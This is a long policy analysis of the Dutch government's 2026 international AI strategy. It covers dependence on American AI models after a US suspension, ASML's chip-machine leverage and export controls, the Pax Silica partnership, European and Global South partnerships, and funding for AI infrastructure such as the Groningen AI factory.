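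On the day it sent the strategy, the cabinet sent the House a separate letter on making the Dutch cloud market more competitive, *Kamerbrief nationaal beleid voor de Nederlandse cloudmarkt* (2026).

### What the EU technology sovereignty package would change

The European Commission presented a package of four proposals on 3 June 2026, nine days before the suspension. According to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, the Commission was responding to geopolitical tension and to Europe's dependence on other countries for cloud services, AI and semiconductors. The package includes a strategy for open-source software, a plan for digital technology and AI in the energy sector, and the Cloud & AI Development Act.

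That act would make the biggest difference to Dutch purchasing. Public buyers must currently give equal access to their contracts to companies from every EU country and from countries with a suitable trade agreement, so a ministry that wants a chatbot cannot simply reserve the contract for a European supplier. The act would introduce a European preference, which would let the ministry favour one. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on the text first.

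The cabinet supports this only cautiously. It wants governments to weigh costs and benefits in each sector, and to use a preference mainly to make the EU more resilient, without shutting out like-minded trading partners. It thinks cloud and AI may qualify. If American companies count as suppliers from a like-minded country, the preference will do little to reduce the dependence that prompted it.

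A preference for European suppliers would give Mistral and others more customers, and so more money to improve their models. It would not supply the missing computing capacity, and it would not have helped anyone who needed Mythos in June. A European supplier may also run its model on American chips or in an American cloud, so public buyers would have to check the whole value chain to know whether they still depended on American technology.

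### Is full independence the right thing to reject?

The ministers' statement that full independence is neither feasible nor desirable closely matches Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026), which Berendsen sent to parliament four days after the suspension began. He wrote there that not every dependence can end, even at the European level, and that dependencies aren't bad by definition because they contribute to prosperity, resilience and efficiency. He argued that the Netherlands should concentrate on the crucial, one-sided ones. He described the United States as the country's most important ally, but also called for a stronger independent European position in the digital domain and warned that a small number of companies controlled access to the most advanced models.

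The month before, the government had blocked an American company from buying the operator of DigiD, the login system for Dutch public services (Darroch, 2026, in *Berendsen*). The decision is a good example of the targeted approach. Preventing such a dependence is much easier than removing it later.

The ministers are clearly right that self-sufficiency in everything, from raw materials to chatbots, is not feasible. Even the United States is not independent, because its chip designers need factories in Taiwan and machines from Veldhoven. But hardly anyone in the Dutch debate is asking for complete independence. The AIV wanted a European AI industry, and the D66 MPs wanted a European model at the top level. The ministers' argument does not settle whether Europe should pay for one excellent model.

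The argument about desirability depends on having several suppliers to choose from. Aerdts used this argument when she called the damage from the ban small because a company that lost Fable could turn to OpenAI or Google. Having several suppliers protects customers if one fails or raises its prices, but it offers much less protection against the US government, which can restrict all three.

Mutual dependence is supposed to deal with that danger. If the Americans need ASML, they have a reason not to cut off the Dutch. This may well deter deliberate pressure, but the strategy offers less protection against unintended disruption, and the June order was probably not directed at the Netherlands. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that other US agencies had not reviewed the order, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the law did not require a review. Officials who act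 that quickly, without consulting colleagues responsible for foreign relations, are unlikely to consider US dependence on ASML's lithography machines.

### When less dependence means less access

The two aims do not conflict for a lot of everyday work. A municipality that uses an open model to summarise letters becomes less dependent and loses almost nothing. The aims conflict when a task requires the best model, and cybersecurity is the clearest case.

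Aerdts urged restraint in using a non-European supplier's model to search for vulnerabilities, because of the risk of dependence. She also acknowledged that companies without the most advanced models could eventually become worse at finding and repairing their weaknesses. Both concerns are reasonable, and she did not say which should prevail. For now, she defended restraint by citing research that other models can often find vulnerabilities too. That is less reassuring if attackers obtain better models than the defenders are using.

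Closer ties with Washington create a different conflict, because better access to American AI could deepen Dutch dependence on it. The US government began relaxing its controls with a list of approved organisations, all of them American. A Dutch hospital or grid operator would gain from being on the next list. But the Netherlands would probably have to offer something in return, and the organisation would build its defences around a tool that the US government could take away again. Opening a Dutch Anthropic office, as Dassen suggested, would not have helped in June, because the order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were.

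Some measures serve both aims. Computing capacity under European control can run a European or open model, and might also make Europe a more attractive partner for an American company short of capacity. If software is built so that an organisation can replace its model within days, the organisation can use the best American model while that is available and limit the damage when it isn't. Continuity plans work in the same way. Dutch influence through chip machines, including in the American-led Pax Silica partnership on supply chains, might also serve both aims. Replaceable models are the cheapest of these measures and need no agreement from anyone abroad, yet the ministers do not mention them in the strategy.

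### The case for moving faster

Bert Hubert, a Dutch software developer and former member of a board that oversees the intelligence services, is a prominent critic of Europe's reliance on American technology. In early 2025 he argued that it was no longer safe for European governments to move to American clouds. In November 2026 he discussed AI on a Dutch current affairs programme on NPO Radio 1, in an episode titled *'We zitten aan het Amerikaanse AI-infuus'* ("We are on the American AI drip"). The episode linked the subject to how easily North Korean and Iranian hackers get into European companies.

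The best reason to act quickly is that leaving becomes more expensive each time a ministry or company builds an American model into its work. Aerdts accepted that this growing dependence increases the risks to data and continuity. European suppliers also need customers now if they are to improve. An organisation that waits for the next suspension will have to find a replacement over a weekend, as everyone did in June.

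Some advocates also set a deadline. The D66 MPs cited *Europe 2031*, a scenario in which Europe gradually becomes irrelevant if it continues on its present course, and asked whether the summer of 2026 was the last realistic moment to change direction. Aerdts agreed that the matter was urgent but reasonably considered such precise predictions too uncertain. On 6 November, the cabinet returned to the scenario and also discussed a Dutch plan for AI in *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026). It recognised their shared message that Europe must act now to keep control of its future. IO+'s *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026) reports that in the same week the cabinet announced €120 million for AI infrastructure, safety and support for smaller businesses. This is a very small amount compared with the €20 billion gigafactory fund that the cabinet had decided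 not to compete for.

One argument against leaving American AI quickly is that the suspension lasted less than three weeks and, by the cabinet's estimate, did little damage. Organisations that give up the best tools are worse off every day, while the interruptions they avoid may be rare and short. Leaving quickly could also lead them to Chinese open models. China could not switch off the copies they had downloaded, but they would depend on Chinese companies for the next version. Even after replacing an American model, they would still rely on American chips and often on an American cloud.

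These objections are strongest for cyber defence and research, where using a weaker model would do the most harm. They are much weaker for government records, benefits and other public services, where a sudden interruption would hurt many people and a good open model can already do much of the work. It would make sense to switch these services first and keep using American models elsewhere, with a replacement ready. The strategy sets no such priorities.

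## Which partners does it seek, and what can its chip industry offer them?

The ministers' hope of bargaining with larger powers rests largely on the Dutch semiconductor industry. They write that its companies give the Netherlands an indispensable role in the global AI value chain, and that this brings economic and diplomatic advantages. They name two of these companies, ASM and ASML. ASM, in Almere, makes machines that build up films of material one layer of atoms at a time. ASML makes lithography machines, which are the main basis for the claim that the Dutch role is indispensable.

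### What ASML's machines do

A chip factory builds a processor in dozens of layers. For each layer, it coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. ASML's older machines, which factories still use for most layers, work with deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. A laser produces this light by turning some 50,000 droplets of molten tin into glowing plasma every second. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors.

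Finer patterns let designers fit more transistors on a chip, and the chip uses less electricity for each calculation. That matters in a data centre running tens of thousands of chips. TSMC uses EUV machines, and so do the makers of the fast memory that sits beside Nvidia's processors.

A factory without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times on an older machine, as the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has done for Huawei. But every extra exposure costs money and adds a chance of misalignment, so fewer of the chips on each wafer work.

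ASML has the whole EUV market and, by most estimates, more than four-fifths of the lithography market overall. Its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon sell only older types of machine. ASML's sales were €32.7 billion in 2025. China bought about a third of its machines by value, and Taiwan and South Korea bought most of the rest. ASML expected China's share to fall to about a fifth in 2026. European factories buy very few of the machines because Europe makes hardly any of the most advanced chips.

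For EUV, then, "indispensable" is accurate, at least for now. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. ASML took about two decades to go from its first prototypes to a machine that factories could rely on. China may need less time because it knows that such a machine can be built and hires people who have built one.

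### How much can the Netherlands do with this position?

ASML's monopoly helps the Netherlands in a negotiation only if the other side believes the Dutch might withhold the company's machines. The Netherlands would find it difficult to withhold them, partly because they contain American parts. Their light sources come from San Diego and are made by Cymer, which ASML bought in 2013. American export rules can apply to a foreign machine if it contains enough American parts or if its makers used certain American technology, and for some lithography machines any American part is enough.

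Since December 2024 the US Commerce Department has exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its broadest rule on chipmaking equipment, because both have comparable controls. The department can withdraw that exemption. The same department cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026.

In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would press allies to tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment for China. Sjoerdsma took the Dutch objections to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and to members of Congress on 23 June. 凤凰网's *荷兰正式加入美方主导的所谓“硅和平”机制* (2026), a report from the news site of Hong Kong's Phoenix Television, gives the fullest account of what he said. He agreed with the Americans about keeping sensitive technology from leaking. But he said that parts of the bill would let Washington interfere in Dutch national security and in the decisions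 of Dutch companies, and that cooperation had to be voluntary and equal. The two governments had already agreed to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, but they still disagreed about selling and servicing the older ones.

The Netherlands would also struggle to apply pressure as quickly as the United States. The US government made two American models unavailable over a single weekend. If the Netherlands stopped shipping EUV machines, TSMC would keep making chips with the machines it has, and the shortage would take many months to appear. Withholding spare parts and service engineers would work faster, but it would hurt everyone who buys advanced chips, including European companies and governments.

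Restricting sales to China can also hurt the Netherlands. ASML funds its research from its sales, and the Chinese customers it loses have a strong reason to finance a Chinese competitor. China can also retaliate, as it did over Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister used a 1952 law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions, fearing that Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe. Within days China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packages most of its chips. These are simple, cheap components that have little to do with AI, but carmakers on three continents ran short of them. The minister suspended the order on 19 November.

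The law also limits when the Netherlands can use export licences as leverage. Under EU law, a government can refuse a licence for reasons of security or human rights, but not to get better access to AI models. Since the end of 2023, the EU has had an anti-coercion instrument. If a qualified majority of member states agrees, the EU can use it to restrict trade, including exports, with a country that uses economic pressure to force a change in policy. If anyone ever openly uses ASML's exports as leverage, it will probably be the EU.

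ASML still brings the Netherlands modest but useful benefits. A country of 18 million people gets meetings in Washington, Seoul and Tokyo that it would not otherwise get, and each of those governments has a reason to keep ASML healthy. The ministers' phrase "economic and diplomatic advantages" describes this fairly. These advantages don't guarantee access to American models, and the Netherlands already had the same monopoly in June.

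### Export licences, secrets and takeovers

Action line 2.4 is about protecting this position. The ministers promise to use Dutch and European security measures to prevent unwanted uses of AI technology and to shield strategic knowledge and infrastructure. The measures they mention all existed before the strategy: export controls on dual-use AI applications (those with both civilian and military uses), efforts to stop high-grade AI knowledge from leaking away, and careful screening of foreign investment.

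**Export control.** An EU regulation of 2021 lists dual-use goods, software and technology that companies need a licence to send outside the EU. Governments can also require a licence for unlisted items, for example if they might end up in a weapon of mass destruction, with the army of a country under an arms embargo, or in a surveillance system used for repression.

The Netherlands has added its own export rules for chipmaking equipment. In 2018 the government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. After American pressure it did not renew the licence in 2019, and ASML never shipped the machine, as Reuters first reported in January 2020. Since September 2023 ASML has also needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. The government extended this requirement to two older models in September 2024 and to some measuring and inspection equipment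 in April 2025. The EU added several kinds of chipmaking equipment to the common list in November 2025.

These rules have disrupted shipments that ASML had expected to make. On 1 January 2024 the company announced that the government had partly revoked a licence for two models, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

Parliament has not always known what the government was agreeing to. In December 2022, after press reports of a deal to restrict exports to China, Hammelburg, Sjoerdsma and colleagues (2022) asked whether the cabinet had accepted such restrictions and, if so, why it had not told the House. Sjoerdsma, then an MP, is now the minister responsible for these licences. The cabinet publishes data on exports of strategic goods throughout the year, but its annual report on the policy is slow to appear. It sent *Het Nederlandse exportcontrolebeleid in 2025* (Dutch government,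 2026) to parliament on 30 October 2026, ten months after the end of 2025.

Applying these rules to AI will be harder than applying them to machines. An official can measure how precisely a lithography machine positions a wafer, but software that recognises diseased potato plants from a drone may, with some retraining, recognise armoured vehicles. Large language models are not on the EU list as such, so the Netherlands would mostly have to rely on the provisions for unlisted goods. The controls also generally exempt software that anyone can freely obtain, so once a developer has openly published a model, the government can generally no longer require an export licence for it. The ministers encourage open models in action line 2.1 but do not discuss this tension with export controls.

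Dutch universities can ask a national contact point for advice on risky partnerships, and the government has been preparing a law to screen researchers who would work with sensitive technology. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML and the chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for passing technical files to people in Russia. Screening might not have stopped him, since he already had the job and the access. It could also make it harder to recruit foreign doctoral students, on whom Dutch AI groups depend heavily, while the ministers want to attract more talent under the strategy's first goal.

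**Investment.** Under a law in force since June 2023, a buyer must notify the economics ministry before acquiring certain Dutch companies, including those that work with sensitive technology such as semiconductors. The minister can attach conditions to the deal or forbid it. The first well-known case was Nexperia's purchase of Nowi, a start-up in Delft that designs energy-harvesting chips. The ministry reviewed the purchase after it was completed and approved it in November 2023. Wingtech had acquired Nexperia in 2019, too early for the law to apply, which helps to explain why the minister later had to use a statute from the 1950s.

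The original list of sensitive technologies did not include AI as a separate category, though the ministry later proposed adding parts of it. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on rules requiring every member state to screen investments in fields such as AI and semiconductors. This closes a gap, because a buyer the Dutch turned away could previously look for a similar company in a country with no screening.

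### Partners along the chain

Under action line 2.2, the Netherlands will strengthen its ties with countries that hold key positions in the value chain, in addition to the EU's partnerships. Cooperation may cover semiconductors, AI chips, critical raw materials, cloud infrastructure, defence innovation and research. The ministers want to keep up with the leading AI countries "where possible and desirable" and to work with like-minded middle powers. Embassies will get more AI expertise so that diplomats can spot opportunities. The government will also talk more often to companies in the chain, with ministers joining when necessary.

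The last promise may matter more than it appears to. In June, only people at Anthropic and the US Commerce Department could tell a Dutch hospital when its access would return, so the cabinet needed good contacts at both.

The November AI vision names four middle powers, and most of the formal agreements with them are the EU's. The table also gives each country's position in Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains.

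| Country | What it brings to the value chain | Main EU digital agreements | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | AI research, minerals | Digital partnership (2023), memorandum on AI (2025) | Observer in May 2026 |
| Japan | Chemicals and inspection machines for EUV production | Digital partnership (2022) | Member |
| Singapore | Chip factories, data centres | Digital partnership (2023), digital trade agreement (2025) | Member |
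| South Korea | Most of the fast memory in AI servers | Digital partnership (2022), digital trade talks concluded in 2025 | Member |

A digital partnership is a framework for regular talks between ministers and officials, often with joint research and work on standards. It gives neither side a right to the other's chips or models. The Netherlands has some ties of its own, mainly in chips. It signed a memorandum on semiconductors with Japan in 2023 and later that year declared a "semiconductor alliance" with South Korea during a state visit.

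South Korea is the best example of the mutual dependence the ministers describe. Samsung and SK Hynix cannot make their newest memory without ASML's machines, and losing these two companies, which are among its largest customers, would badly hurt ASML. The dependence between Japan and the Netherlands is indirect, because chipmakers cannot use ASML's EUV machines without the light-sensitive coating that Japanese companies supply. Canada and Singapore have less to lose if their relations with the Netherlands worsen.

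None of the four can offer a substitute for the best American models, so the case for cooperating with them rests on combined strength. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), an essay from the American think tank Brookings, argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful choice of technology. This is persuasive for things that several countries can pay for jointly, such as computing centres, open models and tests of AI systems. It is less persuasive for a sudden suspension, because each government would be tempted to ask Washington for its own exemption, and the existing agreements do not prevent this.

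### Pax Silica

The strategy does not mention Pax Silica, the most important new partnership of 2026, although Sjoerdsma had signed up to it ten days earlier. The US State Department launched the partnership at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. It covers the physical and industrial basis of AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. CADE's *EU joins Pax Silica declaration on AI and chip supply chains* notes that its scope extends beyond models and software.

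Van Gerven (2025), in *The Netherlands joins US-led push to secure AI and chip supply chains* for the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, reported that the American organisers presented Pax Silica as a response to the "weaponization of interdependence". Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* says more bluntly that the members want to rely less on China for raw materials and manufacturing expertise. ASML made the Netherlands a particularly valuable member for the Americans.

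The Dutch government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) discusses resilience from raw materials to finished products, keeping the country's leading role in chips, and more AI financing and high-tech jobs. It does not mention China.

Sources give different dates for when the Netherlands joined Pax Silica. Bits&Chips reported in December 2025 that it had joined, because it took part in the first summit, but it had not signed the declaration. In May 2026, *Norway Becomes 15th 'Pax Silica' Member* (Doolpa, 2026) still listed it, along with Taiwan, as a non-signing partner. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma signed in Washington on 23 June. The government's own English announcement gives the date as 23 July, a month after the event.

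By early May, fourteen partners had signed with the United States, according to Doolpa's list. Five were European (Britain, Finland, Greece, Norway and Sweden), three were Middle Eastern (Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates), and the other six were Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Australia and the Philippines. Each contributes something different. Norway's task, according to a US announcement reprinted in the Gilmer Mirror as *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026), is to help develop more varied supplies of critical minerals. Ten more countries signed at a second summit on 25 June, two days after the Netherlands did, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

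The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the Commission had signed on behalf of the EU. Estonia also signed, but only as an observer, according to the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026), so not every signatory is a full member.

Membership obliges the Netherlands to do very little. Doolpa describes the declaration as non-binding, and the Dutch announcement mentions no spending, export restrictions or duty to consult before acting, and no American obligations to the Netherlands. The declaration's practical effects will come from the projects and habits of coordination that grow out of it. Digital Policy Alert files the declaration under export licensing, where the Dutch will probably feel the most pressure.

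### Does joining make the Netherlands less dependent?

The Scientific Council for Government Policy found in a report of 25 August 2026 that Europe's vital dependencies are growing. Lohman and Bühler (2026) cited this finding in *De aanpak van strategische afhankelijkheden en de verwerking van kritieke grondstoffen* when they asked ministers about the processing of critical raw materials. China dominates that processing, and the Netherlands cannot build an alternative by itself, but Australia, Norway and India can help.

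Supporters can also point out that Japan, Singapore and South Korea were already members, so the Netherlands meets three of its four chosen middle powers there. American export rules apply to ASML whether or not the Netherlands signs, so staying out would have given no protection from them. The declaration isn't binding, so the country can still refuse a request. Sjoerdsma showed this on the day of the signing by arguing against the MATCH Act in the same city.

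The first argument against Pax Silica is that membership gave allies no warning or priority when the US suspended access to Anthropic's models. The suspension was still in force when the Netherlands signed, and it also covered users in every other member country, including Britain and Japan, which had signed months before. On 26 June, the day after the second summit, the US government restored access to the stronger model for American organisations only. One could reply that Pax Silica deals with supply chains and not with access to models, but then it does not help with the dependence that worried Dutch MPs most that month.

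A deeper objection is that members who replace Chinese suppliers with ones the United States trusts become less vulnerable to China but have fewer alternatives when the United States is the problem. The United States leads the group and decides whom to invite. A partnership of middle powers alone would avoid this dependence, but it would lack the American market and American money.

The membership also fits poorly with the strategy's language about values, because Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are not like-minded countries in the Dutch sense. Economic and security interests evidently outweighed concern for the rule of law. That may be defensible for minerals and investment, but the ministers have not explained the choice.

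On balance, joining was reasonable, and the Netherlands gave up little by doing so. It reduces one dependence but leaves the other about the same. It would serve the strategy's second goal much better if the Dutch used it to ask for a specific commitment, such as notice before the next American order that affects allied users. No such commitment has been published.

The cabinet has tried not to side completely with either the United States or China. On 6 July, three days after sending the strategy, Sjoerdsma left for a three-day trade visit to China. Gore-Langton reported that the November AI vision notes the membership of Pax Silica but also includes a promise to work on "stable and predictable relations" with both countries.

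### One European voice

Action line 2.3 is meant to give the Netherlands more weight by getting the EU to act together. The ministers want a "more assertive, coherent" European policy on AI towards the rest of the world. They would make AI a regular part of the EU's common foreign, security and defence policies, and of its digital and cyber partnerships with other countries. They also want the member states and the Commission to agree on what they tell foreign governments and technology companies, including the companies Europe now depends on.

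Much of this was already Dutch policy. In June 2025 the Commission published an International Digital Strategy, with plans for more digital partnerships and a "Tech Business Offer", a package of European technology for partner countries. In *Fiche*, the cabinet's assessment for parliament, Veldkamp (2025) welcomed the strategy and asked for closer links with foreign and defence policy. But he complained that it mostly collected existing initiatives, and wondered whether it went far enough given the geopolitical threat. The same criticism applies to action line 2.3, which contains no new European instrument.

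Pax Silica shows how far the EU is from acting as one. Finland, Greece and Sweden signed individually, and the Netherlands signed two days before the Commission signed for all member states. The Dutch announcement said that the Commission and other member states intended to follow soon, so there was some coordination. But the EU might have asked for more in return if it had first negotiated as a bloc, with ASML as leverage.

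The ministers plan to use the Dutch presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2029, and the years leading up to it, to strengthen and anchor the common policy. The presidency rotates every six months, and the country holding it sets agendas, chairs most meetings of national ministers and brokers compromises. A small state can achieve a lot this way, particularly on laws that are close to completion.

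The rotating presidency will give the Dutch less influence over foreign policy than over technology, trade and industry, because the EU's foreign policy chief chairs the meetings of foreign ministers and most decisions there need unanimity. The Dutch will also be expected to mediate impartially, which leaves them less room to promote a national agenda.

The bigger difficulty is that the presidency is in 2029, three years after the strategy, and AI companies now release new models every few weeks. The preparation is therefore more important than the presidency itself. The Netherlands has done this kind of work before, as the driving force behind the Semicon Coalition, which began in March 2025 with nine member states that wanted a stronger European chip policy. By September all 27 had signed its declaration. But the coalition had a narrow subject and a Dutch company that everyone wanted to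 keep in Europe, and a common position towards Washington on AI would be far more divisive.

### Trusted partnerships with poorer countries

Four months before the strategy appeared, the Clingendael brief that warned of undesirable dependencies gave the foreign ministry a more detailed idea of what AI diplomacy could be. *AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World* (Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes, 2026), researched for the ministry, proposed "trusted AI partnerships", mainly for countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

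The strategy argues that American and Chinese models reflect the politics of the countries that produce them. China requires generative AI to reflect "socialist core values", and a 2025 US executive order aims to keep what it calls "woke" AI out of the federal government. Countries limited to these suppliers have little say over systems that will soon run in their schools and clinics. Europe could offer them a more open alternative and gain customers, allies and raw materials in return.

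A partnership could combine six elements: training and exchange of talent; help with regulation and auditing; AI applications for particular sectors; infrastructure such as data centres and computing capacity; critical resources; and a "human-centred" approach that includes open models and avoids tying customers to one supplier. The European side would first identify its strengths, then choose partner countries, find out what they need, study rival offers, match supply with demand, and keep updating the result. EU members would specialise instead of all selling the same things. Estonia might lead on digital public services and Germany on industrial robots.

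A brief by Heijmans and colleagues draws on earlier Clingendael research on Egypt, India, Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa and Vietnam. All six countries wanted farming technology and cybersecurity, two fields in which Dutch companies are strong. Health and education technology came next. The brief also recommends working with technologically advanced partners, including India, Brazil and all four middle powers that the cabinet named in November.

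The proposal is strongest on these modest applications, because a Kenyan cooperative that wants to predict crop disease doesn't need the world's best model. It is weaker on infrastructure, because the brief lists data centres and computing capacity among the things the Netherlands can offer, but the country has an overloaded electricity grid and too little computing capacity for its own ambitions. The brief could also address price more fully, since a ministry in Nairobi can download a Chinese model for free and will want to know why it should wait for a European package.

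The ministers took up the general direction of the brief and left out most of the machinery.

| Clingendael's proposal | In the July strategy |
|---|---|
| Build ties with technologically advanced middle powers | Adopted, without names until November |
| Share Dutch experience of regulating AI | Adopted: examples such as the public register of government algorithms, and training on technical standards |
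| Offer a European alternative to American and Chinese AI | Present as an aim: European AI that protects human rights "can" be an alternative |
| Fit applications to what partner countries need | Mostly absent; the same sectors appear as export opportunities |
| Secure critical raw materials through partnerships | A possible subject under action line 2.2 |
| Help partners to obtain computing capacity and data centres | Absent |
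| Work through Global Gateway, the EU's overseas investment programme | Absent |
| Select developing countries as partners | Absent |

The strategy's most serious omission is a list of partner countries. Without one, embassies cannot tell where to focus, and partner governments have nothing to respond to. Trade missions may partly make up for this, but they start from what Dutch companies want to sell.

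On 25 September, the cabinet responded to separate advice from the AIV on relations with the Global South. Its response, *Kabinetsreactie AIV-advies Nederland Europa en het Mondiale Zuiden in een veranderende wereldorde* (2026), linked having a wider range of partners to becoming less dependent on the power of a few. This is very close to Clingendael's reasoning, and it gives the ministers their own reason to name the countries they have in mind.

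## How is the strategy meant to help Dutch companies compete?

The strategy's first goal concerns companies that make and sell AI. The ministers write that the Dutch AI sector is still relatively small and needs customers abroad to grow. They add that a lack of venture capital and a fragmented European market keep companies across the EU from expanding. For example, a start-up in Wageningen that used cameras to spot disease in greenhouse tomatoes would soon run out of Dutch growers to sell to. Expanding to Spain and Poland might cost €20 million, which is hard to raise in the Netherlands, and the company would have to deal with a different language, rules and distributors in each country.

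The ministers give no figures for the size of the sector or for investment in it, so parliament will have no baseline for judging the progress they report in two years. ASML's €1.3 billion investment in Mistral in September 2025 gives some idea of the amounts involved. It was one of the largest Dutch investments in AI, and it went to a French company.

The four action lines under this goal mostly address the shortage of customers. They do much less about capital, which the cabinet leaves largely to two new domestic bodies, the National Agency for Disruptive Innovation and the National Investment Institution. They include no plan for making the European market less fragmented.

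### Joint European investment

Under action line 1.1, the Netherlands will press for large joint EU projects in AI infrastructure and chips. Most of the instruments already exist, and the ministers mainly add a promise to push for more. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body, buys supercomputers together with member states and funds chip development. In March 2025 it awarded up to €61.6 million to Axelera AI, a company in Eindhoven that designs chips for running AI models. The ministers also refer to two Commission plans from 2025, the AI Continent Action Plan and the Apply AI Strategy.

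The Commission hopes its Apply AI Strategy will get companies and public bodies in eleven sectors to adopt AI faster. It has about €1 billion for this until 2027, all from existing EU programmes. In *Beantwoording vragen over 'Fiche*, economics minister Karremans (2026) told MPs in February that the cabinet doubted whether this was enough to make a real difference. He also explained that member states have no formal say in how the Commission divides the money. They can steer joint investment by choosing which projects to co-finance, so a country that contributes little can only lobby. The Dutch cabinet co-finances only projects that fit its own priorities and seem to need Dutch support.

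Smaller projects are easier to arrange. The Netherlands has won EU support for EuropAI, in which Dutch authorities will work with Denmark, Belgium and Luxembourg on AI infrastructure and a marketplace where governments can share applications. Five European Digital Innovation Hubs in the Netherlands already help small businesses test AI before they invest in it. Karremans acknowledged that existing measurements did not cover the effect on productivity, and in the first half of 2026 the hubs were developing a way to measure it.

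### The AI factory in Groningen

The AI factory in Groningen will be a supercomputer designed for AI, with an expertise centre that helps people use it. Start-ups, small companies, researchers and public bodies will be able to apply for computing time. The tomato company could train its model there on a few million photographs and get advice on preparing the data.

In a letter of 19 December, the Dutch government (2025) put the total cost at €202.6 million.

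| Funder | Contribution (€ million) |
|---|---|
| EuroHPC | 71.7 |
| Groningen and northern Drenthe | 60.0 |
| Ministry of Economic Affairs | 31.0 |
| Ministry of Defence | 30.0 |
| Ministry of Education, Culture and Science | 3.9 |
| Ministries of the Interior, Agriculture and Health | 6.0 (2.0 each) |

The regional money comes from Nij Begun, a programme for an area where gas extraction caused years of earthquakes. The defence ministry is paying almost as much as the economics ministry, and the factory's intended uses include security. A new foundation is setting up the factory with SURF, TNO, the regional network Samenwerking Noord and the AI Coalition for the Netherlands, which connects companies, universities and public bodies.

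The government originally expected the expertise centre to start in April 2026. On 1 July the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate (2026) told the House that the centre would start in mid-2026, in the former Niemeyer factory, and that the search for two directors had begun. EuroHPC had opened the tender for the supercomputer, which should be fully available in early 2028. Until then the centre will mainly help Dutch applicants get time on machines in other EU countries.

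The factory is only for the pre-commercial phase. The tomato company could develop its model there, but it would have to run the finished product for paying customers somewhere else, quite possibly in an American cloud.

The economic case for the factory is plausible but supported by little evidence. The government cited a 2023 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.6–4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. This global estimate does not show whether a supercomputer in Groningen is worth €200 million. The consortium must conduct a midterm review in 2029, about a year after the machine becomes fully available.

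### Waiting on the gigafactories

The Commission originally proposed five AI gigafactories, which would be much larger and mostly private. They would train and run the next generation of the most advanced models. Private investors would pay most of the construction costs and all of the running costs, while governments could guarantee to buy computing time. A consortium could compete only if its government had committed money in advance.

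The cabinet decided not to commit any money to a gigafactory. In its letter of 31 March, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate (2026) cited the lack of room in the budget and a study by the consultancy Ecorys. The study found that a single huge site is useful mainly for training the most advanced models, which no Dutch company could yet do. Several smaller sites are enough for inference, which means running models that have already been trained. However, Ecorys expected Dutch demand for inference to grow strongly and thought that a gigafactory built for that purpose could be worthwhile.

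The cabinet prefers to let computing capacity grow with demand. Dutch organisations can already apply for time on EuroHPC's computers, and the ministry expects that they can later buy time in other countries' gigafactories at market prices. Companies may also build a large computing centre in the Netherlands without public money if they can get the permits.

MPs challenged this in written questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2026). They asked how Dutch users could count on computing power in other member states if it became scarce and those countries protected their own interests. They also asked whether it was realistic to expect the market to pay for everything. The cabinet had used the Wennink report, a 2025 study of the country's future prosperity, to support its position, but that report had pointed to lagging private investment.

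EU law makes it difficult for one member state to shut out customers from another, so the risk is smaller than with an American supplier. But in a shortage, the Netherlands will not have the computing time that a government can secure by paying in advance. The timing of the decision is also hard to defend. The cabinet declined to commit money in March while it was still working out how much computing power the government itself needed. According to IO+, it will not set out the country's needs and a plan for the Groningen factory until early 2027. It is also working on a broader approach to data centres.

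### What the €120 million is for

The €120 million in the November coverage is a subsidy for Dutch companies that take part in IPCEI-AI, a European AI project. The IO+ article says the money is for participation from 2027. Monterie (2026), in *Kabinet steekt 120 miljoen euro in industriële ai*, had already found the sum in the economics ministry's budget in September and identified the project. The introduction to the IO+ article also lists infrastructure, safety and support for small businesses, which makes the money seem to cover all three, but the subsidy does not pay for a safety institute.

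An Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI) allows governments to subsidise companies more generously than EU state aid rules normally permit, if the work crosses borders and benefits the whole European market. The participants in IPCEI-AI have selected more than 150 projects, with a total investment of over €10 billion, most of it private. Nineteen member states signed a joint manifesto in September. They want to make industrial AI cheaper to develop, especially for smaller companies, and to build shared infrastructure that reduces Europe's dependence on American and Chinese technology companies.

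The Dutch contribution is only about 1% of the total, but it is the clearest example of funding for action line 1.1. The cabinet gains some influence over European projects by co-financing them.

The finance ministers separately proposed on 3 November to spend tens of millions of euros more on the police, public prosecutors and AI plans, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet trekt miljoenen uit voor politie en AI* (2026). They hoped to accommodate opposition parties, whose support for the tax plan was still uncertain.

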